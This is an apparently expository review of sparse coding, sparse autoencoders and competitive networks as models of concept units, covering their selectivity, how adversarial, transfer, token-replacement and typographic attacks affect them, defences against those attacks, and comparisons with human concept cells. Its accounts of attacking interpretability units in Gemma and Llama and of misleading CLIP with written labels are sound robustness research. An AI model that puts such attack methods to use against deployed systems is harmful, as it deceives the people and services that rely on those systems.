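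SAEs also need to be compared with simpler methods. According to O'Neill and colleagues, an earlier study of an image network found that *k*-means clustering produced more interpretable units than SAEs did. Similarly, *k*-means sometimes did better than sparse coding in Waydo's experiments. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, cite researchers who question whether SAE units outperform simple baselines when data are scarce or differ from the training data.

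Pach and colleagues compared their SAE units with CLIP's own units, which are easy to beat on selectivity if superposition makes most of them polysemantic. An SAE with random patterns would be another useful baseline. With thousands of units and only 20 active at a time, some random units might also respond to just a few similar images. Hu and colleagues found that sparse inference worked almost as well with random patterns as with learned ones when a classifier used the whole code. Comparing individual learned and random units would show how much of their selectivity comes from learning and how much from the limit on active units.

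## How competition changes a unit's response to small perturbations

In LCA, a unit's activation depends on which other units are active, so a small change to the input can affect the unit both directly and through the units that compete with it. This makes it harder to activate a unit with the wrong input, but it can also make an active unit easier to weaken. Paiton and colleagues explain the first effect geometrically, using the sets of inputs that produce the same activation in a unit.

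### Flat and curved response surfaces

An iso-response surface is a set of inputs that give a unit the same activation. For two-pixel images, which can be drawn as points on paper, the surface is a line.

If an ordinary unit receives the image directly, its surfaces of constant activation are flat. Its activation depends only on its drive, which is the match between the input and the unit's pattern, and a change at right angles to the pattern leaves the drive the same. The surfaces stay flat when a threshold is applied to the drive.

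In LCA, the same change usually alters the drive of another unit, which may then inhibit the first. In the two-pattern example, unit 1 had the pattern (1, 0), unit 2 had the pattern (0.8, 0.6), and the threshold was 0.1. The table shows the effect of changing the second pixel, a change at right angles to pattern 1.

| Input | Unit 1, feedforward layer | Unit 1, LCA | Unit 2, LCA |
|---|---|---|---|
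| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| (1, 0.2) | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| (1, −0.2) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| (1.22, 0.2) | 1.12 | 0.9 | 0.28 |

Adding 0.2 to the second pixel raises unit 2's drive from 0.8 to 0.92, which is enough to activate it. Unit 2 then inhibits unit 1 by 0.8 × 0.28, or 0.22, so unit 1 falls from 0.9 to 0.68. Returning unit 1 to 0.9 requires raising the first pixel to 1.22. Lowering the second pixel by 0.2 has no effect, because no competing unit has a pattern in that direction.

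The line along which unit 1 stays at 0.9 is therefore straight until the second pixel reaches 0.033, where unit 2 switches on and the line bends away from the origin. With hundreds of patterns, competing units lie in many directions, and the small bends add up to something like a curved surface.

To find out how common such bends are, Paiton and colleagues trained LCA networks with two, four and ten times as many units as pixels on patches of natural scenes. They examined 100 units per network, each in 600 flat slices through image space. The surfaces bent away from the origin in nearly all the slices relevant to the data, and bent more strongly in networks with more units. Every slice contained the unit's own pattern, which makes competition more likely than in a slice chosen completely at random.

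### Raising and lowering a competing unit

An attacker who knows how a unit's activation depends on each pixel can change the activation most, for a perturbation of a given size, by moving the input at right angles to the iso-response surface. For an ordinary unit, this direction is always parallel to the unit's pattern, so the attacker adds some of the pattern and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. For a unit whose surfaces bend away from the origin, the best direction leads first towards the pattern and then along it, so the attacker also has to remove whatever activates the competing units.

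Suppose the input is (0.8, 0.6), which is exactly unit 2's pattern, and an attacker wants to activate unit 1. In the feedforward layer, unit 1's activation is already 0.7 before the attack. In LCA, unit 1 is silent, and raising its activation to 0.7 takes a perturbation of length 0.45, which is large for an input of length 1. The perturbed input is about (1.07, 0.24), which is much closer in direction to unit 1's pattern.

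Competition can, however, make a unit's activation easier to lower. If the input is (1, 0) and an attacker can change it by a length of up to 0.2, the best attack on the feedforward unit reduces its activation from 0.9 to 0.7. The best attack on the LCA unit reduces its activation to 0.61, because the attacker can weaken the match with pattern 1 and activate unit 2 at the same time. The bend that makes the unit selective thus gives an attacker a second way to weaken it. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that their geometric argument predicts the direction of an attack but not how large it must be.

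### Tests of selectivity

Paiton and colleagues first tested whether competition makes units more selective for the angle of an edge. They compared LCA with a linear autoencoder and an SAE whose units did not compete, each with 768 units trained on one million patches of natural scenes. Units in all three networks learned edge-like patterns. They then presented striped images at 16 angles and calculated each unit's circular variance, which is 0 if the unit prefers a single angle and 1 if it responds equally to all. LCA units were the most selective, for both fine and coarse patterns.

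The three networks had learned different patterns, which could explain some of this. So for natural images, the researchers gave a linear network the same patterns as the LCA network. For each unit, they counted the image patches that evoked at least half of its highest activation. (The main text of the paper by Paiton and colleagues gives 100,000 test patches, but the appendix gives 10,000.) Fewer patches reached this threshold for LCA units than for linear units, and those that did were closer in angle to the unit's pattern.

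This comparison still does not isolate the effect of competition, because the linear network had no threshold. If a linear unit's highest activation is 4, every patch that reaches 2 counts. With a threshold of 0.8, which the researchers used in the two larger LCA networks, the highest activation would be 3.2 even without competition, and a patch would need a drive of 2.4 to count. A feedforward layer with the same patterns and threshold would have been a better control.

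### Attacks on digit and photograph classifiers

Paiton and colleagues used MNIST digits and a grey-scale version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, for the attacks. They compared networks with an LCA first layer to networks with an ordinary feedforward first layer. One or two further layers classified the image.

For each of 10,000 test images, they picked a wrong category at random and changed the pixels step by step until the network assigned that category 90% confidence. They had first adjusted the networks so that a given confidence corresponded to about the same accuracy for both networks in each pair. The perturbation could be any size that kept pixel values within their normal range, so the test measured how much an image had to change to reach 90% confidence.

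The networks with LCA needed a larger average change in all but one comparison. On MNIST, the altered digits often resembled the target category. One attack made a 1 look like a 3, as the geometry predicts. On CIFAR-10, the advantage was smaller and the altered photographs did not recognisably resemble the target category. The advantage also shrank when the classifier had an extra layer. Doubling the number of first-layer units did not increase the advantage, although surfaces curve more in larger dictionaries. Paiton and colleagues suspect that their dictionaries were still too small for the extra curvature to matter.

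A defence can appear to work because it prevents the attacker from calculating a useful direction. The researchers inspected these calculations by hand, and their attacks always reached 90% confidence. A second kind of attack on the smallest MNIST networks gave similar results, so the extra robustness was probably real.

All the networks classified about 98% to 99% of the unaltered MNIST digits correctly, but on the harder CIFAR-10 images the LCA networks were between one and five percentage points less accurate than their counterparts. The largest difference was 56% against 61%.

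The experiment changed the training as well as the competition. The LCA layer learned to reconstruct images without labels, whereas the feedforward layer learned from labels together with the rest of its network. Some of the robustness may therefore come from the patterns LCA learned. Testing this would require a feedforward first layer with the LCA patterns and a newly trained classifier on top.

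### When a sparse code is provably stable

In *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020) prove a limit on how much a sparse code can change when an attacker adds a perturbation of length at most ν to the input. Their result depends on how close the silent units are to becoming active and on how much the patterns overlap.

A silent unit's pattern matches the residual (the input minus the reconstruction) by at most λ. The unit's margin is λ minus this match, and active units have a margin of zero. The encoder gap is the smallest margin left after setting aside the *s* units with the smallest margins.

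The proof has two steps. A perturbation of length ν moves the reconstruction by at most ν, so the residual moves by at most 2ν. If the encoder gap is larger than 2ν, none of the units outside the set of *s* can reach the threshold, so they all stay silent. The change in the code then involves at most *s* units, and its length is limited by

$$\lVert a(x+v)-a(x)\rVert_2\le\frac{\nu}{\sqrt{1-\eta}}$$

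Here *v* is the perturbation, and η measures how much combinations of up to *s* patterns can cancel out. It is 0 if the patterns do not overlap and approaches 1 if some combination almost cancels out completely. The requirement that η stay below 1 is called the restricted isometry property.

In the two-pattern example with the input (1, 0), unit 2's pattern has a match of 0.08 with the residual, so its margin is 0.02. With *s* = 1, the encoder gap is also 0.02, and the theorem guarantees that unit 2 stays silent for any perturbation shorter than 0.01. The unit actually stays silent for perturbations up to 0.033, about three times the guaranteed limit.

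The perturbation of 0.2 is far outside this range. If *s* is 2, both units may be active and no other units need to stay silent. But η is then 0.8, and the code can change by up to 2.24 times the perturbation, or 0.45. The actual change, from (0.9, 0) to (0.68, 0.28), has a length of 0.36.

Sulam and colleagues prove that a classifier using the code will give the same answer as long as ν stays below two limits. One is half the encoder gap, and the other grows with the classifier's lead for its chosen category and shrinks as η increases. Calculating η exactly is generally impractical, so they replace it with an upper bound, the largest total overlap between one pattern and any *s* − 1 others. This bound can quickly become too large to be useful. If a pattern has an overlap of 0.1 with each of ten others, the total is 1, and there is no guarantee for an *s* of 11 or more.

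Sulam and colleagues tested the guarantee on 200 MNIST digits, with a dictionary of 256 patterns. Since the encoder gap cannot exceed λ, the guarantee cannot cover perturbations longer than λ/2, which was 0.1 in one network and 0.15 in the other. The theory assumes images have a length of at most 1, so these limits are 10% and 15% of the maximum image length. Within these limits, the share of digits that were both correctly classified and guaranteed was comparable to that of randomized smoothing, a standard method that classifies many noisy copies of an image. A higher λ extends the guarantee but makes the code less detailed. They also found positive encoder gaps for CIFAR-10 photographs but did not report guaranteed accuracy for them.

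### Stability does not require competition

*Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2022) extends this kind of guarantee to ordinary feedforward networks, where units also stay silent if they are far enough below their thresholds. For a single feedforward layer with patterns of length one, a margin of ν is enough, which is half the margin that the proof for sparse coding requires. Competition can still help by pushing more units below their thresholds, but the guarantee alone does not show that a layer with competition is more robust.

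An earlier theoretical paper, *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures* (Romano, Aberdam and colleagues, 2018), compares ordinary feedforward layers with layers that solve the sparse coding objective. According to its analysis, the sparse coding layers are more robust to adversarial noise if every image is a sparse combination of known patterns. Real images do not satisfy this assumption exactly, but the sparse coding networks were also more robust in tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These tests used an attack that changes each image in a single step, so they are weaker evidence than the tests by Paiton and colleagues, which used step-by-step attacks.

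### Overlap in learned dictionaries

The guarantee of Sulam and colleagues applies less well to sparse coding networks whose patterns overlap more. They trained their dictionary with a penalty on overlap, and with 256 patterns for images of 784 pixels, the patterns could be nearly unrelated. Ordinary sparse coding has no such penalty and often uses more patterns than pixels.

Luther and Seung (2022), in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, trained an ordinary dictionary of 784 patterns on MNIST and measured how much the code changed relative to a tiny change in the image. If two active patterns have an overlap of *r*, a change in the direction of their difference becomes 1/√(1 − *r*) times as large in the code, or about 2.24 times as large when *r* is 0.8.

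Combinations of many patterns can amplify a change much more. For the first digit in the collection, 122 units were active, and no two of their patterns had an overlap much above 0.6. An overlap of 0.6 alone would amplify a change by a factor of about 1.6, but the worst combination of patterns amplified it by 6.3. This corresponds to an η of about 0.975, so the guarantee would allow large changes in the code even if the encoder gap were large enough.

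The next experiment compared three kinds of change: random noise, a slight warping of the digit, and a small step towards another image. The sparse code was least sensitive to noise and most sensitive to warping at all five values of λ tested. In a feedforward network trained to recognise digits, the hidden layer was less sensitive to warping than to a step towards another image, which is desirable for recognition. A classifier that assigns each image to the category of its most similar training example also did worse with the sparse codes than with raw pixels.

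These results are compatible with the robustness that Paiton and colleagues found. As Luther and Seung point out, adversarial perturbations of feedforward networks resemble noise, to which sparse codes respond little. Paiton and colleagues also measured the classifier's output, and a classifier trained on many labelled examples can compensate for an unstable code. A concept unit's own activation is supposed to indicate the concept, so there is no classifier to correct for its instability.

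### From image features to concept units

Paiton and colleagues studied units for edges and parts of digits, whose patterns are small images. Moving an input towards such a pattern makes it look more like the pattern. The pattern of Kim and colleagues' Halle Berry unit consists of states in the layers below. An attacker would have to move those states towards the pattern, but this would not necessarily make the photograph look more like Berry, because the lower layers might turn a faint change in the pixels into a large change in their states.

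The stability guarantee is also hard to apply to that network. Sulam and colleagues analysed a single layer without feedback from higher layers. With about 103 joint units active at once, *s* would have to be at least 103. Even an average overlap of 0.01 between one pattern and 102 others would then push the bound on η above 1, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

Competition between face units can silence the unit for the wrong actress, but it could also weaken the correct unit. For example, a photograph of Berry that slightly resembled Anne Hathaway could activate a unit for Hathaway, which would then inhibit Berry's. Whether this happens depends on the learned patterns, and neither the geometry nor the guarantee predicts it.

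Neither argument applies to invariance across photographs, because two pictures of Berry usually differ by far more than the perturbations the guarantee covers. A unit could keep responding to one picture of her under every small adversarial perturbation and still not respond to another picture.

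## Testing the robustness of sparse codes and concept units

A network may still recognise Halle Berry after an attack has suppressed its Halle Berry unit, because other units also carry information about her. The unit may also keep responding when the classifier's output changes. Researchers therefore have to test classification and the unit's response separately. They also have to check whether the wrong input, such as a photograph of another woman with Berry's name written on it, can activate the unit.

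Test results depend heavily on what the attacker knows. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on one network and tries it on another. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows every weight and computation of the target, including its defence.

### Attacks computed on other networks

Springer and colleagues used transfer attacks on Kim and colleagues' network of faces and names. They fine-tuned five ImageNet-pretrained convolutional networks to tell Berry from other people. They then perturbed the 150 test images by repeatedly changing the pixels in the direction that increased the error of one of the five, DenseNet121.

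The perturbations made DenseNet121 misclassify every image. They also made the other four convolutional networks much less accurate, and reduced accuracy more than random noise of similar strength did. But they had almost no effect on a linear classifier that used the joint layer of the sparse coding network.

The attacker knew nothing about the sparse coding network, and the comparison favoured it. The four other networks had learned from ImageNet, like DenseNet121, so they probably relied on some of the same features. The sparse coding network had learned only from faces and names, so it may have resisted the attack because it differed from DenseNet121 rather than because it was robust in general. A fairer test would compute the perturbations on a second sparse coding network, which Springer and colleagues leave to future work.

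They also attacked the sparse coding network more directly, changing single pixels to estimate how its output depended on the image. Perturbations based on these estimates did fool the network, but the paper gives no success rate.

In *Modeling Biological Immunity to Adversarial Examples*, Kim, Rego and colleagues (2020) tested sparse coding as a filter. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs using the gradients of an ordinary classifier, ResNet50, and applied their defence afterwards, so this attack didn't account for the defence either. A simulated retina turned each photograph into noisy spikes, and LCA computed a sparse code from them. In one version, higher layers also sent feedback to lower ones. The table shows the percentage of photographs classified correctly, with two standard image filters for comparison.

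| Processing before classification | Original photographs | Attacked photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 9.5 |
| Strong JPEG compression | 45.9 | 23.5 |
| Total variation smoothing | 40.8 | 25.3 |
| Retina | 46.8 | 30.2 |
| Retina and sparse coding | 48.8 | 35.4 |
| Retina, sparse coding and feedback | 48.2 | 35.7 |

The retina accounts for most of the improvement. Sparse coding raised accuracy on attacked photographs by 5.2 percentage points, and feedback raised it by only 0.3. The correct label was among the classifier's top five answers for 67.7% of attacked photographs without feedback and 65.4% with it. Kim, Rego and colleagues call their model's output "inherently immune to adversarial examples", but even the best version was 12.5 points less accurate on attacked photographs than on the originals.

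### Attacks on the sparse coding layer itself

*LCANets* (2022) reports white-box attacks on convolutional networks whose first layer runs LCA. These networks were about as accurate as standard ones on unaltered images and video, and significantly more accurate on corrupted images, but they were "not very robust to white-box attacks". In the slides for *LCANets*, Teti notes that earlier attacks on sparse coding defences had used little or no knowledge of the sparse coding layer. That is true of the transfer attacks above, but Paiton and colleagues had already used gradients to attack small LCA networks.

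In *LCANets++*, Dibbo, Moore and colleagues (2023) used LCA in more than one layer. The task was to recognise the spoken words "yes", "no" and "stop", so guessing would be right about a third of the time. They tested an ordinary network with two convolutional layers, a version with LCA in the first layer and a version with LCA in both.

The white-box attacks could change each input feature only by a limited amount. The one-step attack computes the gradient once and changes every feature by the maximum allowed. The iterative attack takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. The table shows the percentage of recordings classified correctly.

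| Attack | Limit | No LCA | One LCA layer | Two LCA layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 86.6 | 93.9 | 95.0 |
| One-step | 0.01 | 43.9 | 26.1 | 67.9 |
| Iterative | 0.01 | 38.2 | 2.8 | 58.8 |
| One-step | 0.016 | 19.6 | 12.3 | 41.8 |
| Iterative | 0.016 | 14.7 | 0.5 | 58.5 |
| One-step | 0.03 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 41.4 |
| Iterative | 0.03 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 56.7 |

With one LCA layer, the network did worse than the ordinary one under all but one of these attacks. With two, it seemed far more robust, but the results suggest that the attacks missed perturbations that would have fooled it. An iterative attack can reach any input that a one-step attack can, so it should do at least as much damage, yet at a limit of 0.016 or more it left the two-layer network about 15 points more accurate. Raising the limit from 0.016 to 0.03 also made almost no difference.

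Dibbo and colleagues also ran an attack without access to the network's gradients. They queried the network, trained a substitute on its outputs and computed perturbations on the substitute. At the largest perturbation limit, 0.05, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 86.0% for the ordinary network and from 95.0% to 90.5% for the one with two LCA layers. Random noise of the same nominal size lowered it to 85.6% and 90.0%, so the attack was no stronger than noise. The LCA network lost more accuracy under the attack than the ordinary one, 4.5 points against 0.6, and remained more accurate only because its initial accuracy was higher.

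The results for background noise are more convincing. When Dibbo and colleagues mixed noise into the recordings at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels, the ordinary network lost 22.8 points and the one with two LCA layers lost 19.4. In a larger network, ResNet18, the losses were 12.3 points without LCA and 11.8 with several LCA layers.

### How an iterative solver can hide gradients

Most white-box attacks rely on the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel. If the gradient is zero or misleading, the attack can fail even though a small perturbation would work. Researchers call this gradient masking.

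Thresholds are one cause. In the two-pattern example with the input (1, 0), unit 2 has a state of 0.08, below the threshold of 0.1, so its activation is zero. A tiny change to either pixel leaves it at zero, so the gradient of its activation is (0, 0). An attacker can't use this gradient to work out how to activate unit 2, although raising the second pixel by just over 0.033 would be enough.

The attacker can avoid this problem by using the unit's state instead of its activation. As long as only unit 1 is active, the state of unit 2 is

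$$u_2=0.8\,x_1+0.6\,x_2-0.8\,(x_1-0.1)=0.6\,x_2+0.08$$

The gradient of the state is (0, 0.6), which correctly tells the attacker to raise the second pixel and leave the first alone.

Most units in a sparse code are silent, so this obstacle is common. With two LCA layers, a change may have to cross a threshold in each, which could explain why the two-layer speech network seemed much more robust than the one-layer network. Dibbo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

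LCA may run for hundreds of steps, and an exact gradient has to account for all of them. This takes a lot of memory, and numerical errors can build up. If the attacker uses only the last few steps, the gradient may leave out much of the competition between units. If the software treats the finished code as a constant, the gradient is zero.

Estimating the gradient from single-pixel changes, as Springer and colleagues did, avoids these problems but is slow. Each of their images has 4,096 pixels, so one estimate requires computing 4,096 new codes. Training took 6.3 seconds per pair, and at that rate, computing the codes one after another would take about seven hours per image.

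### Adaptive tests and adversarial training

An adaptive test uses an attack designed for the defence being tested. *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, by Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, shows how much this can change the result. Their defence compares each small patch of an image with 500 learned patterns and keeps the 50 strongest matches. It then discards 95% of these at random, removes any that are too weak and keeps little more than the sign of the rest. A decoder converts what remains into an image-sized input for a classifier. The encoder works in a single pass, without LCA's inhibition between similar patterns.

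The random step and the rounding to signs both interfere with gradients. The white-box attack therefore averaged gradients over 40 random runs and computed them using a smooth approximation of the rounding. When the attack could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the defended network still classified 61.28% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly.

Bakiskan and colleagues then built a second network with the same encoder but trained its decoder to reproduce the original image. Perturbations computed on this network lowered the defended network's accuracy to 39.53%. The attacker had full knowledge in both tests, but the first attack was too weak, so its result overstated the defended network's robustness by more than 20 points.

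They compared their defence with adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered by attacks. TRADES is a version that balances accuracy on altered and unaltered images. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 photographs each network classified correctly under the strongest attack tried on it.

| Network | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.10 | 0.00 |
| Standard adversarial training | 79.41 | 42.05 |
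| TRADES | 75.17 | 45.79 |
| Sparse encoder | 80.06 | 39.53 |

The sparse encoder nearly matched adversarial training without learning from any attacked images. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten categories, it classified 65.45% correctly at the same limit, against 59.46% for TRADES and 53.32% for standard adversarial training. Since one improved attack had lowered the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points, another might lower these figures too.

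These results are well below those of the most robust image classifiers. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests CIFAR-10 classifiers under the same limit with a standard set of strong attacks. By 2024, its best entries classified more than 70% of attacked images correctly, using adversarial training, much larger networks and extra training images. Bakiskan and colleagues used a small classifier, so part of the difference comes from network size.

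Sparse coding may be more useful alongside adversarial training than as a replacement for it. *LCANets* reports that an LCA first layer significantly increased the robustness of adversarially trained networks to corruptions and attacks.

### Whether concept units keep their response

The activations of unit 326, the Halle Berry unit in Kim and colleagues' network, barely changed when Springer and colleagues applied the DenseNet121 perturbations or blurred the images slightly. This is good evidence that the unit is stable under these changes, but nobody had designed the perturbations to affect it. Springer and colleagues' direct attack fooled the classifier, which relies heavily on unit 326, but they do not report how the attack affected the unit.

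They also measured how much the perturbations changed the layer just before the output in each network, dividing the average change by the average standard deviation. The result was 0.05 for the sparse coding network, 0.08 for InceptionV3 and 0.44 to 0.68 for the other three networks. InceptionV3 still became much less accurate, so a small average change in a layer does not guarantee a stable answer.

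Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested SAE units in a more demanding way in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They attacked SAEs for the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3 by replacing or adding one token (a word or part of a word). With full access to the model and the SAE, they used gradients to shortlist replacements and then tested them.

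Some attacks aimed to switch particular units on or off. Attempts to switch on a text's least active units always failed, probably because many of these units are dead. The other attacks could change over 60% of the chosen units, and about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. One token could nearly double the overlap between a text's most active units and those of an unrelated text.

However, replacing a single token can be a large change, since the texts had only about five to 30 tokens and the attacks could replace any of them. If an attack changes "Halle Berry won an Oscar" to "Halle Bailey won an Oscar", a unit for Halle Berry should stop responding. Li and colleagues checked whether simple classifiers could still detect the general topic from the language model's activations, such as whether a headline was about business. The share of missed cases rose by at most 4.5 percentage points,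 so the broad topic survived, but this does not show that each unit's specific concept did.

Their synonym test comes closer to preserving the text's meaning. Replacing one word with a synonym left 66% to 73% of the most active units the same, but did not switch on or off any of the individually tracked units, which included those that responded most strongly to the original text. This is encouraging for concept units, which should be among the most active when a text is about their concept. The tests used only text, so they do not show whether a multimodal SAE unit keeps responding to a person's picture.

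*Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that features with a single meaning can make classification more robust. It compared linear classifiers trained on ordinary features from an image network, on the units of an SAE, and on features from a training method that does not allow negative activations. With correct labels on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, all three were 66% to 67% accurate. When 90% of the training labels were wrong, accuracy was 34.4% with ordinary features, 45.9% with SAE units and 48.1% with non-negative features. Both kinds of single-meaning feature also helped when the test images contained random noise, and they helped more as the noise increased.

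This does not contradict Li and colleagues, because Zhang and colleagues did not use adversarial attacks in these tests and measured the accuracy of a classifier that could use all the features. Wrong training labels affect how the classifier learns, but not how a unit responds to a picture.

In *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos trained image classifiers to have more or less selective units. The less selective networks coped better with corruptions such as noise and blur, while the more selective ones were more robust to gradient-based attacks. The result for corruptions seems to conflict with that of Zhang and colleagues, but Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity throughout the network during training, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared only the final features. Neither experiment tested whether a unit for one person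 keeps responding to that person.

### When a written label activates the unit

A typographic attack places misleading text in an image. For example, writing "Goose" on a picture of a cat can lead CLIP to classify the cat as a goose. Goh and colleagues, who found the Spider-Man unit, first described these attacks. The attacks don't require gradients and can be carried out with a pen and a sticky label.

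*SCAM*, a collection of real photographs with misleading handwritten labels, provides the broadest measurement. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that *SCAM* tested 99 vision-language models and found that the labels lowered accuracy by an average of 26%. Text added by computer had much the same effect as handwriting.

Typographic attacks exploit invariance across modalities. A unit that responds to both a picture of Spider-Man and the word "spider" gives later layers the same signal for either, so its activation alone does not distinguish the picture from the word. The unit is working correctly in that it responds to the concept in both forms, but the network errs when it uses this activation as evidence that the object itself is present.

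Competition between units does not always resolve a conflict between a face and a name. Suppose a sparse coding network has one joint pattern for Halle Berry's face and name and another for Jennifer Aniston's, and that the faces and names are all orthogonal vectors of length 1. If the network receives Aniston's face with Berry's name, half of each pattern matches the input. Both units have a drive of 0.71, and neither inhibits the other because their patterns do not overlap. With a threshold of 0.1, both settle at 0.61. If the name's contrast is doubled, Berry's unit rises to 1.31 while Aniston's stays at 0.61, so a high-contrast name can produce a stronger response than a face.

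Kim and colleagues' network has some protection against text written on images because faces and names enter through separate inputs. The network was not trained to recognize words in the face input, so writing Berry's name across a photograph should not activate unit 326 the way her name in the text input does. By contrast, CLIP's image encoder receives the object and the label in the same picture.

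Training against small pixel changes does not remove this weakness. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an adversarially trained version of CLIP remained sensitive to text in images. BLIP2 and SigLIP2 relied less on the text when the object was clear, but still used it when the object was ambiguous.

### Defences against misleading labels

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of CLIP that pass on information about written text in an image. They studied versions of CLIP that divide the image into patches and collect information from them in a summary called the class token. Components called attention heads control which patches contribute to the class token.

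The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the object and the written word from the class token at every layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. By the final layer, the classifiers identified the word with more than 99% accuracy.

To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues added text at a known place in 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went to that place. Starting with the heads that attended to it most, they switched off those whose removal improved accuracy on mislabelled images, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1%. They switched off at most 10.1% of the heads.

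This raised accuracy by up to 22.06 percentage points on ImageNet-100 photographs with misleading words, and by up to 31 points across all the test sets. Accuracy on ordinary images mostly changed by less than one point, and the largest loss was 1.74 points. The researchers could also reduce or increase the written word's influence on CLIP's answer by making the selected heads take less or more information from the image patches.

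Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, used a sparse dictionary to find attention heads in CLIP that respond to text in images. They computed a separate sparse code for each head's output and measured the similarity among the images that activated each unit. Units for objects responded to images that looked alike, while units for words responded to very different images containing similar text. They also scored each unit by how strongly the image patches with text contributed to its activation.

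Redirecting the attention of the text heads to the class token improved accuracy on mislabelled images by up to 46.9% across five versions of CLIP and four test sets, and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1%. Another version of the defence acts only when a head's output is unusually strong compared with its output for images without text. This made the loss on ordinary images even smaller, though harmless text such as a shop sign could presumably also trigger the defence.

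The similarity score can conflict with invariance as a measure of a unit's quality. A unit that responds to both Halle Berry's face and her printed name would score lower than one that responds only to her face, because a face and a printed name look so different. Choosing units by this score alone would therefore favour those without invariance across modalities.

Both defences work by making CLIP worse at using written text. Hufe and colleagues call their models "dyslexic" and recommend them where the danger of misleading text outweighs the value of reading. Their experiments show that the route by which text reaches CLIP's output makes it vulnerable to misleading text. But neither study measured the effect on individual concept units, such as the one for Spider-Man. A unit that depends on the suppressed heads would presumably respond less to names and become a concept unit for pictures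 only.

### A test protocol for a concept unit

For a Halle Berry unit, a robustness test could proceed as follows:

1. Measure on new images how often the unit responds to Berry and how often to other people.
2. Repeat both measurements with noise, blur and changes in lighting at several strengths. Report the accuracy of the whole network separately.
3. Attack the unit with full knowledge of the network. Try to silence it for pictures of Berry and to activate it for pictures of other people, using its internal state wherever its activation is zero.
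4. Check the attack itself. It should do more damage than random noise, an iterative attack should do at least as much as a one-step attack, and a large enough perturbation should always succeed. Also try perturbations from a second sparse coding network and, for a few images, gradients estimated without access to the network's internals.
5. Present Berry's face with another person's name, and another person's face with Berry's name. Compare the responses with those to each face and each name alone, and record which person the network reports.
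6. Run the same tests on a network with the same patterns but no competition, and on an adversarially trained network. Repeat them for several training runs.

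## How far the comparison with human concept cells holds

Researchers do not know all of a human neuron's connections, so they cannot run a white-box attack on it. They have to compare concept units with concept cells by how each responds to pictures and names. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) collected unusually detailed data of this kind in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*. For each person, they presented three pictures, the written name and the spoken name 30 times each, instead of the usual six. In six patients, 35 of 450 units responded to at least one person, giving 47 pairs of a unit and a person it responded to.

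### Similar properties, different measurements

The first three human figures below come from this experiment, and the last is Waydo's estimate.

| Property | Human neurons | Artificial units |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | 28 of 35 responsive units responded to only one of the people tested | A threshold on unit 326 recognised Halle Berry with nearly 85% accuracy |
| Invariance to picture | After a response to one picture of a person, 78% chance of a response to another | No hit rate reported for unit 326 or CLIP's Trump unit |
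| Invariance to written name | 38% of the 47 pairs | 306 of 512 joint units responded to some face and some name |
| Share of units active for one input | About 0.2% to 1% | About 20% in Kim and colleagues' joint layer, at most 0.2% in Lanza and colleagues' SAE |

Only the last row uses roughly the same definition for the human and artificial figures. Even there, the human estimate includes only strong responses, while the artificial figures include every activation above zero. A stricter threshold would lower the 20% figure, and the SAE's share is a design choice.

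The name figures are not comparable, because Rey, Gori and colleagues required the name to belong to the same person as the picture. The selectivity figures also come from very different tests. Each human session included only three to five people, so a neuron had little chance to respond to more than one of them.

Familiarity matters for both human concept cells and artificial networks, but for different reasons. Researchers usually show patients celebrities, relatives and places they know, because these evoke more responses. For an artificial network, familiarity is how often something appears in the training data, which is why Kim and colleagues added pictures of Berry. A patient's sister may matter far more to the patient than a celebrity who appears in the news every day, but these networks have no equivalent of this personal importance.

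Human neurons also seem to learn faster. They can start responding to a new person within a day or two, while Kim and colleagues' network went through up to 370 pictures of Berry three times. However, the network also had to learn what faces look like from those pictures, whereas the patients had known that since childhood. A fairer test would add a new person to a trained network and count how many pictures it takes before a unit responds to that person.

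### Concepts, distributed codes or regions of face space

Quian Quiroga and colleagues interpret the neurons as a sparse code for concepts. If a neuron represents only the person, its firing should not depend on which picture of that person the patient saw. Rey, Gori and colleagues tested this with pairs of pictures of the same person that both evoked a response. The responses differed significantly in strength in 20% of the pairs and in timing in 8%. A decoder, a program that guesses the picture from the number of spikes, beat chance for only seven of the 35 units. Responses to a picture and a written name differed more often, in strength in 35% of pairs and in timing in 44%.

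The researchers conclude that these neurons are nearly binary, responding either fully or not at all, whereas neurons in the visual cortex respond more or less strongly depending on the picture. But a binary response does not show that a neuron represents only one concept. In an earlier dataset from the same group, some neurons responded to two different people or things, and the strength of the response differed in only 14% of those pairs. A neuron's firing strength is therefore little help in identifying which person the patient saw. As Rey, Gori and colleagues point out, the brain has to tell people apart by which group of neurons is active.

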